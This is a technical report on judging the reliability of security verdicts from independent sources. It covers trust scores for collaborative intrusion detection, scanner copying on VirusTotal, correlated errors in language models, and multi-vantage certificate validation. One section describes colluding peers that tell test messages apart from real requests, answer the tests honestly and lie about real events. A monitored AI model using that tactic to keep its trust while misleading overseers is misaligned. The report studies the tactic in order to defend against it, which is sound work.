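### From answers to a trust score

The detector rounds each score to one of ten levels and counts how often the peer has reached each level. These counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely the peer is to reach each level in future and how certain that estimate is. After the nth answer, the update is

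γ(n) = λ^Δt × γ(n − 1) + S_n.

γ is the list of ten counts, and S_n is a list with a 1 at the level of the new answer and zeros elsewhere. Δt is the time since the previous answer. The forgetting factor λ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value makes old answers fade faster. A new peer starts with counts that add up to 10, spread evenly over the levels, so it has to earn its reputation.

The trust score is the average level, weighted by the counts:

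T = (w₁γ₁ + w₂γ₂ + … + w₁₀γ₁₀) / γ₀.

γ₀ is the sum of the counts. The weight w of a level can simply be the level itself, as Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2009), in *Robust and Scalable Trust Management for Collaborative Intrusion Detection*, chose in an earlier version of the design. The uncertainty of the score is

σ = s / √(1 + γ₀),

where s is the standard deviation of the peer's past levels. The detector treats T − 2σ and T + 2σ as lower and upper bounds. If a peer has a score of 0.9 and a spread s of 0.2, its lower bound is 0.80 when the counts add up to 15, and 0.86 when they add up to 99.

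Forgetting old answers helps a detector lower its trust sooner when an honest peer starts to lie. In a simplified example, a peer has no starting counts and gives one answer per unit of time, which is either right or wrong. With λ = 0.9, each step removes a tenth of the old count and adds one new answer, so after a long honest record the count settles at 10. If the peer then starts to lie, its score after m lies is 0.9^m, which is 0.53 after six lies and drops below one half, to 0.48, after seven. With no forgetting and 50 honest answers, the score after m lies is 50 / (50 + m), so it takes 51 lies to fall below one half.

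In the actual design, forgetting depends on elapsed time, so the testing rate matters. If λ is 0.9 per day and the detector sends two tests a day, the lying peer falls below one half after 14 lies, which takes a week. If the detector raises the rate to 20 tests a day as soon as the lying starts, the peer falls below one half after 19 lies, in less than a day.

Forgetting also means that a detector can never stop testing its peers. At two tests a day, the counts for a peer never add up to more than about 20, however long the detector has been testing it.

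### Combining the advice

The detector ignores any peer whose lower bound is below a threshold, which was 0.8 in the simulations. It averages the other answers, weighted by trust:

advice = (T₁a₁ + T₂a₂ + …) / (T₁ + T₂ + …).

For example, a hospital's detector might query three peers about a suspicious program. The university's detector has a trust score of 0.95 and returns 0.9. The electricity company's detector has a trust score of 0.85 and returns 0.3. The bank's detector has a trust score of 0.9, but it has answered so few queries that the lower bound on its score is 0.7, so the hospital's detector ignores it. The combined advice is (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.3) / 1.8, or about 0.62.

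The result depends mostly on which peers pass the threshold, and the weights make little difference. Every peer that passes has a score between 0.8 and 1, so the most trusted counts at most 1.25 times as much as the least trusted. In the 2009 version, Fung and colleagues also gave more weight to nearby peers, because neighbouring machines are more likely to face the same attacks.

The peers never have to agree. The university could ask about the same program, consult different peers and reach the opposite conclusion. Not requiring agreement avoids the message exchanges that a Byzantine protocol needs, but it means the group has no common decision.

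A detector sends most tests to peers near the threshold. A peer gets 20 tests a day if its score is above the threshold but its lower bound is below it, and 10 if its score is below the threshold but its upper bound is above it. If both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, the peer gets two tests a day.

### What the simulations found

Fung and colleagues tested the design only in simulation, without real detectors or traffic. They placed detectors on a four-by-four grid and gave each one low, medium or high expertise (0.05, 0.5 or 0.95). A probability formula generated the detectors' answers, which were more accurate for detectors with more expertise and for easier questions.

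In the first experiment, a detector tested 30 honest peers, ten at each of three levels of expertise. The trust scores settled after about 30 days and ranked the three groups correctly. In another experiment, 40 expert peers answered dishonestly in four different ways. Those that always gave the most damaging answer ended with the lowest scores. Peers that exaggerated danger kept higher scores than those that played it down, which is the intended effect of the factor of 1.5.

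The researchers also let the detectors choose their own partners. Each detector first puts new peers on a probation list, where it tests them but ignores their advice. In a network of 100 honest detectors, each ended up with partners of similar expertise. Fung and colleagues call this fair, and it rewards good advice, since detectors answer their most trusted peers first. But the weakest detectors, which need the most help, get advice mainly from other weak ones. When 50 dishonest detectors joined, they tended to partner with each other.

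### New identities and sudden betrayals

A peer with a bad record can try to rejoin under a new name, and an attacker can create many false identities at once. A certificate authority makes this harder by issuing only one identity for each combination of user and machine. Newcomers also start with low trust. In simulation, a newcomer that behaved well needed four to five days to reach a trust score of 0.8. It needed three days in the group's earlier model (Fung, Baysal and colleagues, 2008, *Trust Management for Host-Based Collaborative Intrusion Detection*) and less than one day in an older model by Duma and colleagues.

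Larger starting counts slow newcomers down further, but they don't stop a patient attacker. The limit on identities is also weak against someone who controls a botnet, because every hijacked machine can register as a genuine member. A group of hospitals and banks could do better by checking each organisation before it joins.

Betrayal, where a trusted peer starts to lie, is harder to prevent. In one simulation, a detector had seven peers, one of which was an expert that answered honestly for 50 days and then began to lie. The quality of the peers' combined advice dropped sharply on the first day of lying under all three trust models. It recovered much faster in the two models with forgetting, which give less weight to older test results. Of these two, the newer model recovered slightly faster; it also sends more tests when a peer's behaviour changes.

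A dishonest peer can also alternate between lying and answering honestly. Fung and colleagues simulated peers that lied for two days and then answered honestly for six. In the simplified model above, with λ = 0.9 per day and a steady rate of tests, such a peer's score recovers to about 0.82 by the end of the honest days. But the lower bound on its score is still below 0.8, even at 20 tests a day, so the detector keeps ignoring it. A peer that stayed honest for longer between lies could regain the detector's trust. Li, Meng and Kwok later studied a variant of this attack in *Investigating the influence of special on-off attacks on challenge-based collaborative intrusion detection*.

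Fung and colleagues conclude that their design still detects intrusions well when most peers are dishonest. That may overstate the result. The detector in this experiment had 15 peers, and the dishonest ones were all among the five experts. If the highest dishonest share they tested, 80%, refers to the experts, only four of the 15 peers were dishonest.

### When peers work together

The 2009 paper left collusion to future work. The 2011 paper argues that collusion would not harm the system, because each detector relies only on its own experience and never asks one peer about another. Dishonest peers therefore can't raise each other's reputations or ruin an honest peer's.

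Dishonest peers can still give the same false advice. If a detector trusts five peers about equally and three of them rate a highly dangerous event 0, meaning harmless, the combined rating is about 0.4, even if the other two rate it 1. The dishonest peers first have to earn that trust by answering test messages correctly, so the defence depends on whether they can tell the tests from real requests.

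In *PMFA*, Li, Meng and colleagues identified the passive message fingerprint attack, in which colluding peers compare the messages they receive and use patterns in how the detector sends them to work out which are tests. The peers then answer the tests honestly and lie about real events. Their trust scores stay high because the scores mostly measure how they behave when they know they are being tested.

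Checking the answers to real requests afterwards has little effect on a peer's score when most of its answers are to tests. If a peer gets ten tests for every real request, answers all the tests correctly and lies about every real event, its score settles at 10/11, or about 0.91. With enough answers, even the lower bound on its score stays above 0.8, although administrators have caught every lie. A detector could avoid this by keeping a separate score for confirmed real requests, but it would have fewer answers to judge by.

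One proposed defence is to change how detectors send tests so that the pattern is harder to recognise. Li and Kwok found that the attack could still work against an improved sending strategy, because colluding peers can also learn from the context of the network (*Challenge-based collaborative intrusion detection networks under passive message fingerprint attack*). Li, Meng and colleagues (2018) proposed bait messages to expose the attackers (*Identifying passive message fingerprint attacks via honey challenge in collaborative intrusion detection*). Li, Meng and colleagues also proposed verifying messages (*Towards Securing Challenge-Based Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks via Message Verification*).

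### A Snort system without peer testing

Some recent systems share alerts without testing the detectors that send them. Davies, Hashem Eiza and colleagues (2025), in *A Collaborative Intrusion Detection System Using Snort IDS Nodes*, installed Snort, an open-source intrusion detector, on nine virtual machines. The machines send their logs to a central machine, which stores them and passes them to LogScale, a log-analysis product from CrowdStrike. A security team can then look for patterns across all nine machines.

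The researchers simulated attacks such as port scans and floods of network messages, and reported better accuracy than a single detector achieved. They wrote the detection rules for these attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle unfamiliar ones.

In the design, the central machine accepts logs only from approved detectors, but an attacker who took over one of them could still send false logs. The nine detectors are also copies of one master image, so their judgements aren't independent. Test messages would be fairly simple to add. The central machine could send a harmless imitation of a known attack past one detector and check whether the alert arrives.

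### Trust notices between vendors

In the systems above, each detector has to discover a bad peer for itself. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) proposes a standard way to pass on such discoveries. It covers mobile phone networks, where AI agents from one vendor may use software tools from another. If the second vendor finds a fault in its tool and restricts it, the first vendor's agents may not find out and may keep using it.

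In the proposal's main example, a tool that recommends antenna settings receives a faulty model update. The tool's trust score starts at 100. It loses 18 points because the tool's recommendations drift from the approved range, 10 because network performance falls, and 3 for another anomaly. The score is now 69, below the limit of 70, so the tool's status changes from "trusted" to "monitored". The vendor's system sends a standard notice to all subscribers, and the other vendor's agent stops using the tool.

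A monitored tool can still change settings. By default, the system waits at least 24 hours before restricting the tool to reading data, and another four before blocking it completely. These delays prevent overreaction to a brief fault, but they would be far too long for a security update that had started to make detectors miss attacks. Operators can skip the waiting times by changing the policy.

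In a simulation with three vendors, 15 agents and 30 tools, Sharma and colleagues found a median delay of 55.1 milliseconds before other vendors learn of a problem. The simulation added three assumed delays: 5 to 20 milliseconds to update the score, 8 to 50 to deliver the notice and 2 to 25 to process it. The midpoints of these ranges add to 55, so the result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The result excludes the time a vendor needs to notice that its tool is faulty, which could be hours or days. The researchers built a prototype and checked that its functions worked, but did not measure its delays.

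In the simulation, the exact speed of a notice seemed to hardly matter. The average number of harmful tool uses before containment was 7.71 with no trust system, 3.82 when each vendor monitored only its own tools, and 3.01 with standard notices. Slowing the notices to half a second raised the average only to 3.22.

A notice is only useful if the vendor is honest. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that vendors have reasons to hide their own faults and exaggerate those of competitors, but the design does not prevent this. Tests by the receiving side would not depend on the vendor's honesty.

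### Judging a peer's verdict on an update

Nobody appears to have used challenge-based trust to judge verdicts on candidate updates, so the changes this would require are inferences from the designs above.

The test questions would have to be updates with known faults. To test the bank, for example, the group could send it a model that no longer recognises port scans and see whether the bank rejects it. But the bank could easily recognise a test the group made itself, because real candidates carry the supplier's signature and reach every network at about the same time. The supplier would therefore have to produce the decoys, and nobody must be able to install one by accident. It could give all candidates, including decoys, a signature that only test machines accept, and sign a real update for general use only after the networks have approved it.

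Each question would also need one right answer, so the group couldn't ask for verdicts based on each network's own traffic. It could instead ask for results that should be the same everywhere, such as whether the update crashes or its recall on a shared set of attacks. Validators would have to answer before seeing each other's results. Otherwise, they could gain trust by copying. Even then, a good score would show only that a validator tests carefully and reports honestly on shared data, and it could still lie about its own traffic.

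Updates also arrive too slowly for the original settings. With one verdict a week and a forgetting factor of 0.9 per day, a single mistake would cut a perfect score to 0.48. If the factor applied per verdict instead, the same mistake would cut it only to 0.9, but the score would depend on several months of results. Sending more decoys would provide evidence faster, though each one takes as much work to test as a real update.

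The largest difference is how much harm a single lie can do. A false answer about an alert affects one event at one detector, whereas a false approval could help to install a backdoor on every network. An attacker could give honest verdicts for months and then lie once, and its trust score would fall only afterwards. It would therefore be safer to use trust scores to decide which validators may vote, and still require a quorum for the decision.

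The networks would then have to agree on one list of voters, although each has its own scores. If they pooled the scores, dishonest members could praise each other and discredit honest ones. Fung and colleagues avoided this by keeping scores private. Networks that decide separately whether to install an update could also keep their scores private and weight the verdicts however they liked.

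## Malware scanners: when agreement is not independent

Trust scores can identify a validator that often gives bad verdicts, but not a group of generally good validators that all make the same mistakes. When such validators agree, even a large majority may provide little more evidence than a single vote. The best-documented example comes from VirusTotal, a website that has run many companies' malware scanners on the same files since 2004.

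Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) explains that VirusTotal looks for the file's hash in its records and, if there is no match, sends the file to about 70 outside security companies. The user gets each scanner's result and a total, such as 34 detections out of 72. VirusTotal's *How it works* describes the site as an aggregator, so users have to decide for themselves whether the file is malware. Most researchers choose a threshold t and treat a file as malware if at least t scanners flag it. This threshold is a quorum that counts votes to reject the file.

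*MH-1M* (2025) describes a comparison of thresholds for labelling Android apps as malware, from one scanner detection to eight. Higher thresholds made the malware labels more reliable but significantly reduced recall. An extra detection makes a label more reliable only if it adds new evidence, which it often doesn't.

### Kaspersky's ten false detections

The security company Kaspersky demonstrated the problem to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. *On the way to better testing*, a post on its research blog Securelist, describes the method. Kaspersky created 20 harmless programs and made its own scanner flag ten of them. Over the next few days it uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal again. After ten days, other companies' scanners also flagged all ten, and as many as 14 of those companies flagged the same file.

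A German computer magazine had earlier tried this with one clean file, which more than 20 scanners flagged some months later. (Krebs on Security (2015), summarising a Reuters story, credits the magazine with the ten-file test, which seems to mix up the two experiments.)

The figure of 14 is a maximum. In WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), researchers at the rival company ESET noted that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files. ESET's own scanner had flagged none. The programs themselves may also have triggered some scanners' broad rules for spotting unfamiliar malware, and Kaspersky accepted that this probably explained part of the result. Kaspersky's account gives no results for the ten files without a false detection, which would have been the obvious comparison.

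Even so, few people disputed that copying happened. Kaspersky admitted that other scanners' results had sometimes influenced its own detections. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* gives an example from the same year. Panda's products deliberately flagged a harmless test file so that customers could check that the products were working. Within days, Kaspersky's scanner flagged the file too.

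Kaspersky blamed the way magazines tested antivirus products. Testers used hundreds of thousands of files, too many to check by hand, and relied partly on other scanners to decide which were malicious. A scanner could therefore lose marks for correctly ignoring a harmless file that its competitors had flagged. A group of networks would create the same incentive to agree with others if it judged validators by how often they voted with the majority.

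In an August 2015 story republished by Lincoln Daily News, Reuters reported claims by former Kaspersky employees that the company's engineers had put malicious code into copies of common software files and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal, hoping that rivals' scanners would then flag the clean originals. Kaspersky denied the allegations. Its statement in *Kaspersky accused of creating fake malware to trip up competitors* describes a single experiment in 2010 with 20 harmless files, which it had made public.

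### What VirusTotal allows

VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) tells antivirus companies not to copy each other's detections without examining the files. It also requires companies that receive other scanners' results to make their own scanner available on the site. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses*, the security company Trend Micro claimed at the time that some smaller firms did no research of their own and used VirusTotal's data as their list of malware.

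VirusTotal's *Historic Terms of Service* (2021), since replaced, also limited experiments. They prohibited using the site to prove a concept or to bait or discredit a security company. Repeating Kaspersky's test would probably have broken that rule, which made copying harder for outsiders to measure.

Companies can still see each other's results. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) announced a membership tier that guarantees scanner companies continuous access to its data feeds. This access helps a company learn about malware it missed, but it also lets the company see its competitors' verdicts before settling on its own.

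Mistakes are easier to spread than to correct. VirusTotal's *False Positive Contacts* explains that the site can't change a scanner's result, so the owner of a wrongly flagged file has to contact each company separately. If 14 companies copy another company's error, the owner has to persuade all 15 to correct it.

### Scanners that change their results together

In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), Zhu, Shi and colleagues tracked 14,423 Windows programs over 396 days and obtained data on 378 of those days. All the programs were new to VirusTotal at the start, and about half had at least one detection on the first day. The researchers had VirusTotal rescan every file daily and recorded the results from 65 scanners.

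Individual results were unstable. The scanners switched between "harmless" and "malicious" about 2.6 million times, and 68% of these switches were part of glitches that soon reversed. In 67% of all switches, the scanner had received an update since its previous scan.

Voting handled this instability well. With a threshold of one detection, 41.6% of the files changed verdict at some point during the study. Raising the threshold to two cut this to 3.1%, because two scanners rarely had a glitch on the same file at the same time.

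Voting is much less reliable when scanners share errors. Zhu and colleagues compared when each pair of scanners changed their results, and found that 16 of the 65 scanners formed five tight groups. The largest group contained six scanners with different brand names, and any two of them had nearly identical histories of results on about 98% of the files. One mistake shared by all six would be enough to reach a threshold of five scanners, and 15 of the 115 research papers in the team's survey used a threshold of five or more.

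Two accurate scanners would agree most of the time even if they worked independently, so high agreement doesn't prove that scanners depend on each other. The timing of changes in their results is better evidence. On one file, five of the six scanners changed their results on exactly the same days, which would be very unlikely for independent scanners.

Some of the links between scanners have simple explanations. Zhu and colleagues note that AVG and Avast belong to one company, and that ZoneAlarm uses Kaspersky's scanning engine. In *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (2018), seven scanners flag a file called rabbit.exe under the same name, down to a five-digit number. *ClarAVy* (2025) lists licensing, shared ownership and copying as the main causes of these links, and adds that other causes remain poorly understood. The ClarAVy tool combines scanner results to identify malware families, and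 counts related products as one vote when they give the same answer. This requires an up-to-date list of which companies license technology from each other.

Scanners can also share an error without copying each other. Zhu and colleagues took two harmless programs and made 80 versions of them with tools that scramble code to make it hard to analyse. Malware authors use such tools, but so do ordinary companies protecting their software. About three quarters of the scanners flagged at least some of the files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. Many scanners apparently treated scrambling itself as a sign of malware.

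When the test included these files, the threshold had to be between 45 and 55 scanners for at least 95% of detections to be correct. At that threshold, the vote caught only about half the malware. The figures may not generalise, because the harmless files came from two programs and the malware from four.

Many scanners can also miss the same malware. *AndroTruth* (2025) reports that more than 42 scanners flagged even the hardest-to-detect samples of one Android malware family, Cookiethief, while some samples of another, Gigabud, had no detections. Lowering the number of detections required to label a file as malware does not help when every scanner misses it.

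### Twenty-seven programs and the same mistakes

Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, two or more fail on the same run about three times in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the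 answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of cases. If p₁ to p₂₇ are their failure rates and failures are independent, the chance that none fails in a given case is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁ / (1 − p₁) + p₂ / (1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇ / (1 − p₂₇)].

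Two or more therefore fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. The observed failure rates give about 127 such cases in a million, but the actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and students at different universities shared some of them. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They did not think the specification was to blame.

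The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of inaccuracies.

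### Language models share errors too

Writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are trying the method again now that language models have made extra versions cheap. Networks could also use several language models to review a candidate update. Both methods work best if the models make different mistakes.

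Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among the 71 models in the Helm collection, when two models both answered a question wrongly, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

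Sharing a developer raised the Hugging Face figure by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. But models from different companies also tended to make the same errors, especially if they were more accurate. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

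These percentages don't translate directly into votes on an update. A validator can only approve or reject, so two validators that are both wrong about an update always give the same verdict. How often that happens matters more, and the percentages don't measure it. Some overlap is also natural, because one wrong answer to a question is often more plausible than the others.

In another experiment, which is closer to testing updates, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models' work. The marking model made less accurate models look better than they were, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was sometimes especially large for models from the same company. A similar problem could arise if a supplier used one language model to write detection rules and the validators used the same model to review them.

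### Five validators with a shared flaw

Even a modest shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit of voting. Suppose five validators each miss 10% of bad updates, and three rejections block an update. A bad update passes if at least three validators miss it. If their misses are independent, the chance of this is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009, or 0.9%.

Now suppose a shared flaw makes all five miss the same 5% of bad updates. They might all rely on one faulty definition, for example, as CrowdStrike's validator did. To keep each validator's overall miss rate at 10%, each must miss about 5.3% of the remaining updates, this time independently. A majority then misses about 0.13% of those, so the total is

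0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013 ≈ 0.051, or 5.1%.

Nearly six times as many bad updates get through, although each validator's individual record is exactly as good as before. Adding validators with the same flaw or making the quorum stricter barely helps:

| Validators and rule | Bad updates missed, independent | Bad updates missed, shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Five, three rejections block | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Five, one rejection blocks | 0.001% | 5.0% |
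| Nine, five rejections block | 0.09% | 5.0% |

One validator without the flaw can make a large difference, but only if the others can't outvote it. Suppose one of the five does not share the flaw but misses 10% of bad updates by itself. Under majority voting, the group still misses about 5.2%. If one rejection is enough to block an update, the group misses only 0.5%.

That rule increases false alarms. If each of the five validators wrongly rejects 5% of good updates, and these errors are independent, about 23% of good updates will receive at least one rejection. The group should therefore treat a lone rejection as a reason to hold the update and investigate.

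### Making verdicts more independent

Knight and Leveson argued that engineers should look for common causes of failure and design against them, rather than rely on chance to make separate versions differ. Networks could do this in several ways.

The networks could test updates on different data. The BaFFLe experiments suggest that this reduces false alarms, but they don't show that it helps a group catch more bad updates. Different data also makes honest disagreement more common, and it won't help if a new attack is missing from everyone's traffic.

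Using products from different vendors adds licence costs and takes more staff time. The VirusTotal groups show that products with different brand names may not be different scanners, so buyers would have to ask whose engine each one uses. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) found 76 scanners on VirusTotal but only 72 companies behind them.

Different kinds of tool may provide more variety than different brands. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three tools on about 67,000 "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. The tools were VirusTotal, a static analyser (which inspects code without running it) and a scanner called SkillSpector. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that the add-on registry had judged malicious, while SkillSpector issued warnings for only 6.8%. The study attributes the gap to where malware hides, which is usually in the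 code packaged with a skill, and antivirus scanners are built to inspect code. (The comparison flatters VirusTotal if the registry used its results to reach those judgements.)

The drawback is that the scanners often disagree. Of the 35,600 skills with at least one warning, 81.9% had a warning from only one tool and 1.31% had warnings from all three. *After the Party* (2026) also compared three scanners on agent skills and found conflicting results for 23,702 of 61,990 listings, or 38%. It estimates that only about half of VirusTotal's warnings were correct, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Tools that rarely agree may be finding different threats or raising different false alarms, and somebody has to investigate to find out which.

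Networks that use language models could choose different base models, the general models that developers adapt for particular tasks. The results from Kim and colleagues suggest that this would help a little, though models from different companies may still make similar errors. Some networks might also have to accept a less accurate model, since the most accurate ones had the most similar errors.

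### Sealing the verdicts

To prevent copying, validators could commit to their verdicts before seeing anyone else's. Each validator would combine its verdict with its own name, the update's hash and a long random number, then publish a hash of the result. Once all the validators have published their hashes, they would reveal their verdicts and random numbers, and everyone could recompute the hashes to check that nobody had changed a verdict.

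The random number is necessary because there are only two possible verdicts. Without it, anyone could compute the hash of each and see which matched. Including the validator's name in the hash stops a lazy validator from republishing another validator's hash and later repeating what the other reveals.

Sealing verdicts adds a round of messages, and everyone must wait for the slowest validator. The group also needs a rule for a validator that publishes a hash, sees the others' verdicts and then refuses to reveal its own. Crash reports should be exempt from sealing, because delaying them could let a faulty update crash more machines.

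There seem to be no trials of sealed verdicts for security updates. Kaspersky's experiment suggests that sealing would remove a source of false agreement, but it would not make validators independent. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately and still made the same mistakes. Sealing also can't stop dishonest validators from agreeing on their verdicts in private.

A group could also use decoy updates, as for trust scores, to measure how independent its validators are. It would count the decoys that two validators both miss. With 200 decoys and the miss rates from the example above, about two would get past both validators if they were independent, and about ten or eleven if they shared the flaw. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

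Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence for software that must almost never fail. Validators that miss one bad update in ten are much easier to study, because their failures are common enough to count. But preparing 200 faulty updates to test them would take a lot of work, and the test would reveal a shared flaw only if some of those updates triggered it.

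## Web certificates: a required check from several networks

Since 2025, the organisations that issue web certificates have had to use several distant places on the internet to check most requests. They must now refuse a request if too many of those places fail to confirm it. This report includes the procedure, called multi-perspective issuance corroboration, because it is a working cross-network check with binding rules on how many observers must agree, how the observers must be separated and what happens when they disagree. It is not an AI system and does not judge software updates.

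### How traffic can mislead one observer

A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real website at an address. Before issuing one for a hospital's website, a certificate authority must confirm that the applicant controls the domain. It typically gives the applicant a random value to put in a file on the site, then fetches the file and checks for the value.

An attacker can divert that fetch. Internet operators use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which blocks of addresses they can reach, and a dishonest operator can falsely announce the hospital's block. Some operators, usually those with the shortest connections to the dishonest one, then send it traffic meant for the hospital, while others keep using the correct route. If the authority's traffic is diverted, the attacker can request a certificate in the hospital's name and answer the check in the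 hospital's place.

In *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP*, Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues (2018) carried out such attacks on domains they had registered for the purpose and obtained bogus certificates from all of the top five authorities. From a sample of 1.8 million certificates, they estimated that an average of 70% of operators could attack a given domain this way. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024), which made the new check compulsory, cites criminal attacks of this kind on two cryptocurrency services, KLAYswap and Celer Bridge.

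The researchers proposed that authorities repeat the check from several places. A false announcement that misleads an observer in Denver may not affect an observer in Frankfurt. The Frankfurt observer would then reach the hospital's real site and find no random value there.

Checking from several networks doesn't help if the false announcement spreads everywhere. Routers prefer the more specific of two announcements, so an attacker who announces a smaller block inside the hospital's block can capture traffic from almost the whole internet, which would fool all the observers at once. Birge-Lee and colleagues found that 72% of domains were vulnerable to this attack, and proposed a separate defence in which the certificate authority distrusts very new routes. With limits that would have delayed one legitimate certificate in 800, an attacker would have had to keep the diversion going for 30 hours,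 which gives operators time to notice.

### What Let's Encrypt measured

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, introduced checks from several places in February 2020. In *Multi-Perspective Validation Improves Domain Validation Security*, Aas, McCarney and Shoemaker (2020) wrote that they believed Let's Encrypt was the first authority to do so at scale.

*Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt* (Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. One of Let's Encrypt's own data centres, in Denver or Salt Lake City, checks the domain, as do remote observers in Oregon, Ohio and Frankfurt. Let's Encrypt issues the certificate only if its own check succeeds and at least two of the three remote observers confirm the result.

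The authority's own check must still pass before it issues a certificate, so the remote observers can block a certificate but cannot cause the authority to issue one that the old system would have refused. Let's Encrypt could therefore rent the observers from a commercial cloud provider, at roughly $100 a month each, without the security audits that its own data centres need.

To measure the protection, the researchers launched 62 real diversions against their own domains. They also simulated attacks by 1,000 randomly chosen operators on domains that Let's Encrypt serves. The table's last column gives the share of those operators that could not have obtained a certificate for the median domain.

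| Who must confirm | Real attacks blocked | Simulated operators blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Own data centre | 48% | 62% |
| Own data centre and two of three remote observers | 67% | 94% |
| Own data centre and all three remote observers | 94% | 98% |

The real attacks started from only a few places, some of them unusually well connected, and the simulation relied on an inferred map of the internet. The simulated figures also leave out attacks on the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into addresses. A later study that included them, *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* (2023), put the median at 88%, compared with 76% for a single observer. It estimated that two more observers at other cloud providers would raise the median to over 97%.

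Allowing one remote observer to disagree also let more of the real attacks succeed. About 20 of the 62 succeeded under the two-of-three rule, but only four would have succeeded if all three remote observers had to confirm. In the other 16 or so, exactly one remote observer reached the true site, but the other two were enough to meet the quorum.

The delay was negligible. The observers worked in parallel, and the remote ones usually finished before the authority's own data centre.

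False refusals were a bigger problem. Over 20 days in September 2020, at least one remote observer failed to confirm in 1.2% of 451 million checks. Tolerating one failure halved the number of certificates refused, but about 1% still failed at first each day. Many succeeded on a later attempt. By the end of the period, 0.65% of 36.8 million certificates, or about 240,000, remained unsigned because of remote failures. This figure slightly overstates the lasting harm because applicants refused in the last few days had little time to retry.

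Let's Encrypt had prepared by recording the remote results without acting on them. It then enforced the rule for all but 99 accounts, most of them linked to large hosting companies that wanted more time, and ended the exceptions in June 2020.

### The quorum rules

The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers. Its members passed the 2024 ballot with no votes against. The Forum's rules become binding when browser makers adopt and enforce them, because website owners have little reason to buy certificates that browsers reject.

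The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* raise the minimum number of remote observers in steps:

| From | Minimum remote observers | If the quorum fails |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | 2 | The authority may still issue |
| 15 September 2025 | 2 | The authority must refuse |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | The authority must refuse |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | The authority must refuse |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 | The authority must refuse |

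Authorities had the first six months to find faults before a failed quorum blocked anyone from getting a certificate. One authority, SSL.com, announced in *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration (MPIC) Arrives* that it would start refusing certificates on 2 September 2025, 13 days before the deadline.

An authority with two to five remote observers may issue a certificate if no more than one fails to confirm, and an authority with six or more may issue one if no more than two fail. The quorum is a count of confirmations, so an authority with five remote observers needs four confirmations as well as its own successful check. A later draft of the rules, the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026), keeps these numbers.

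Oddly, adding a sixth observer can make an attack easier, because the authority still needs only four confirmations. Suppose a diversion has misled the authority's own data centre and has an independent 50% chance of misleading each remote observer. It misleads at least four out of five with probability

(5 + 1) / 32 ≈ 19%,

and at least four out of six with probability

(15 + 6 + 1) / 64 ≈ 34%.

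In return, the authority can tolerate two harmless failures. (Real diversions tend to mislead neighbouring observers together, so the exact figures will differ.)

The observers must be at least 500 km from each other and from the authority's own checking point. Since March 2026, the observers that confirm the authority's result must also be in the regions of at least two Regional Internet Registries, the bodies that hand out internet addresses in different parts of the world. Observers may not share stored DNS answers, because one poisoned answer could then corrupt all their checks. The DNS servers they use must also be at least 500 km apart.

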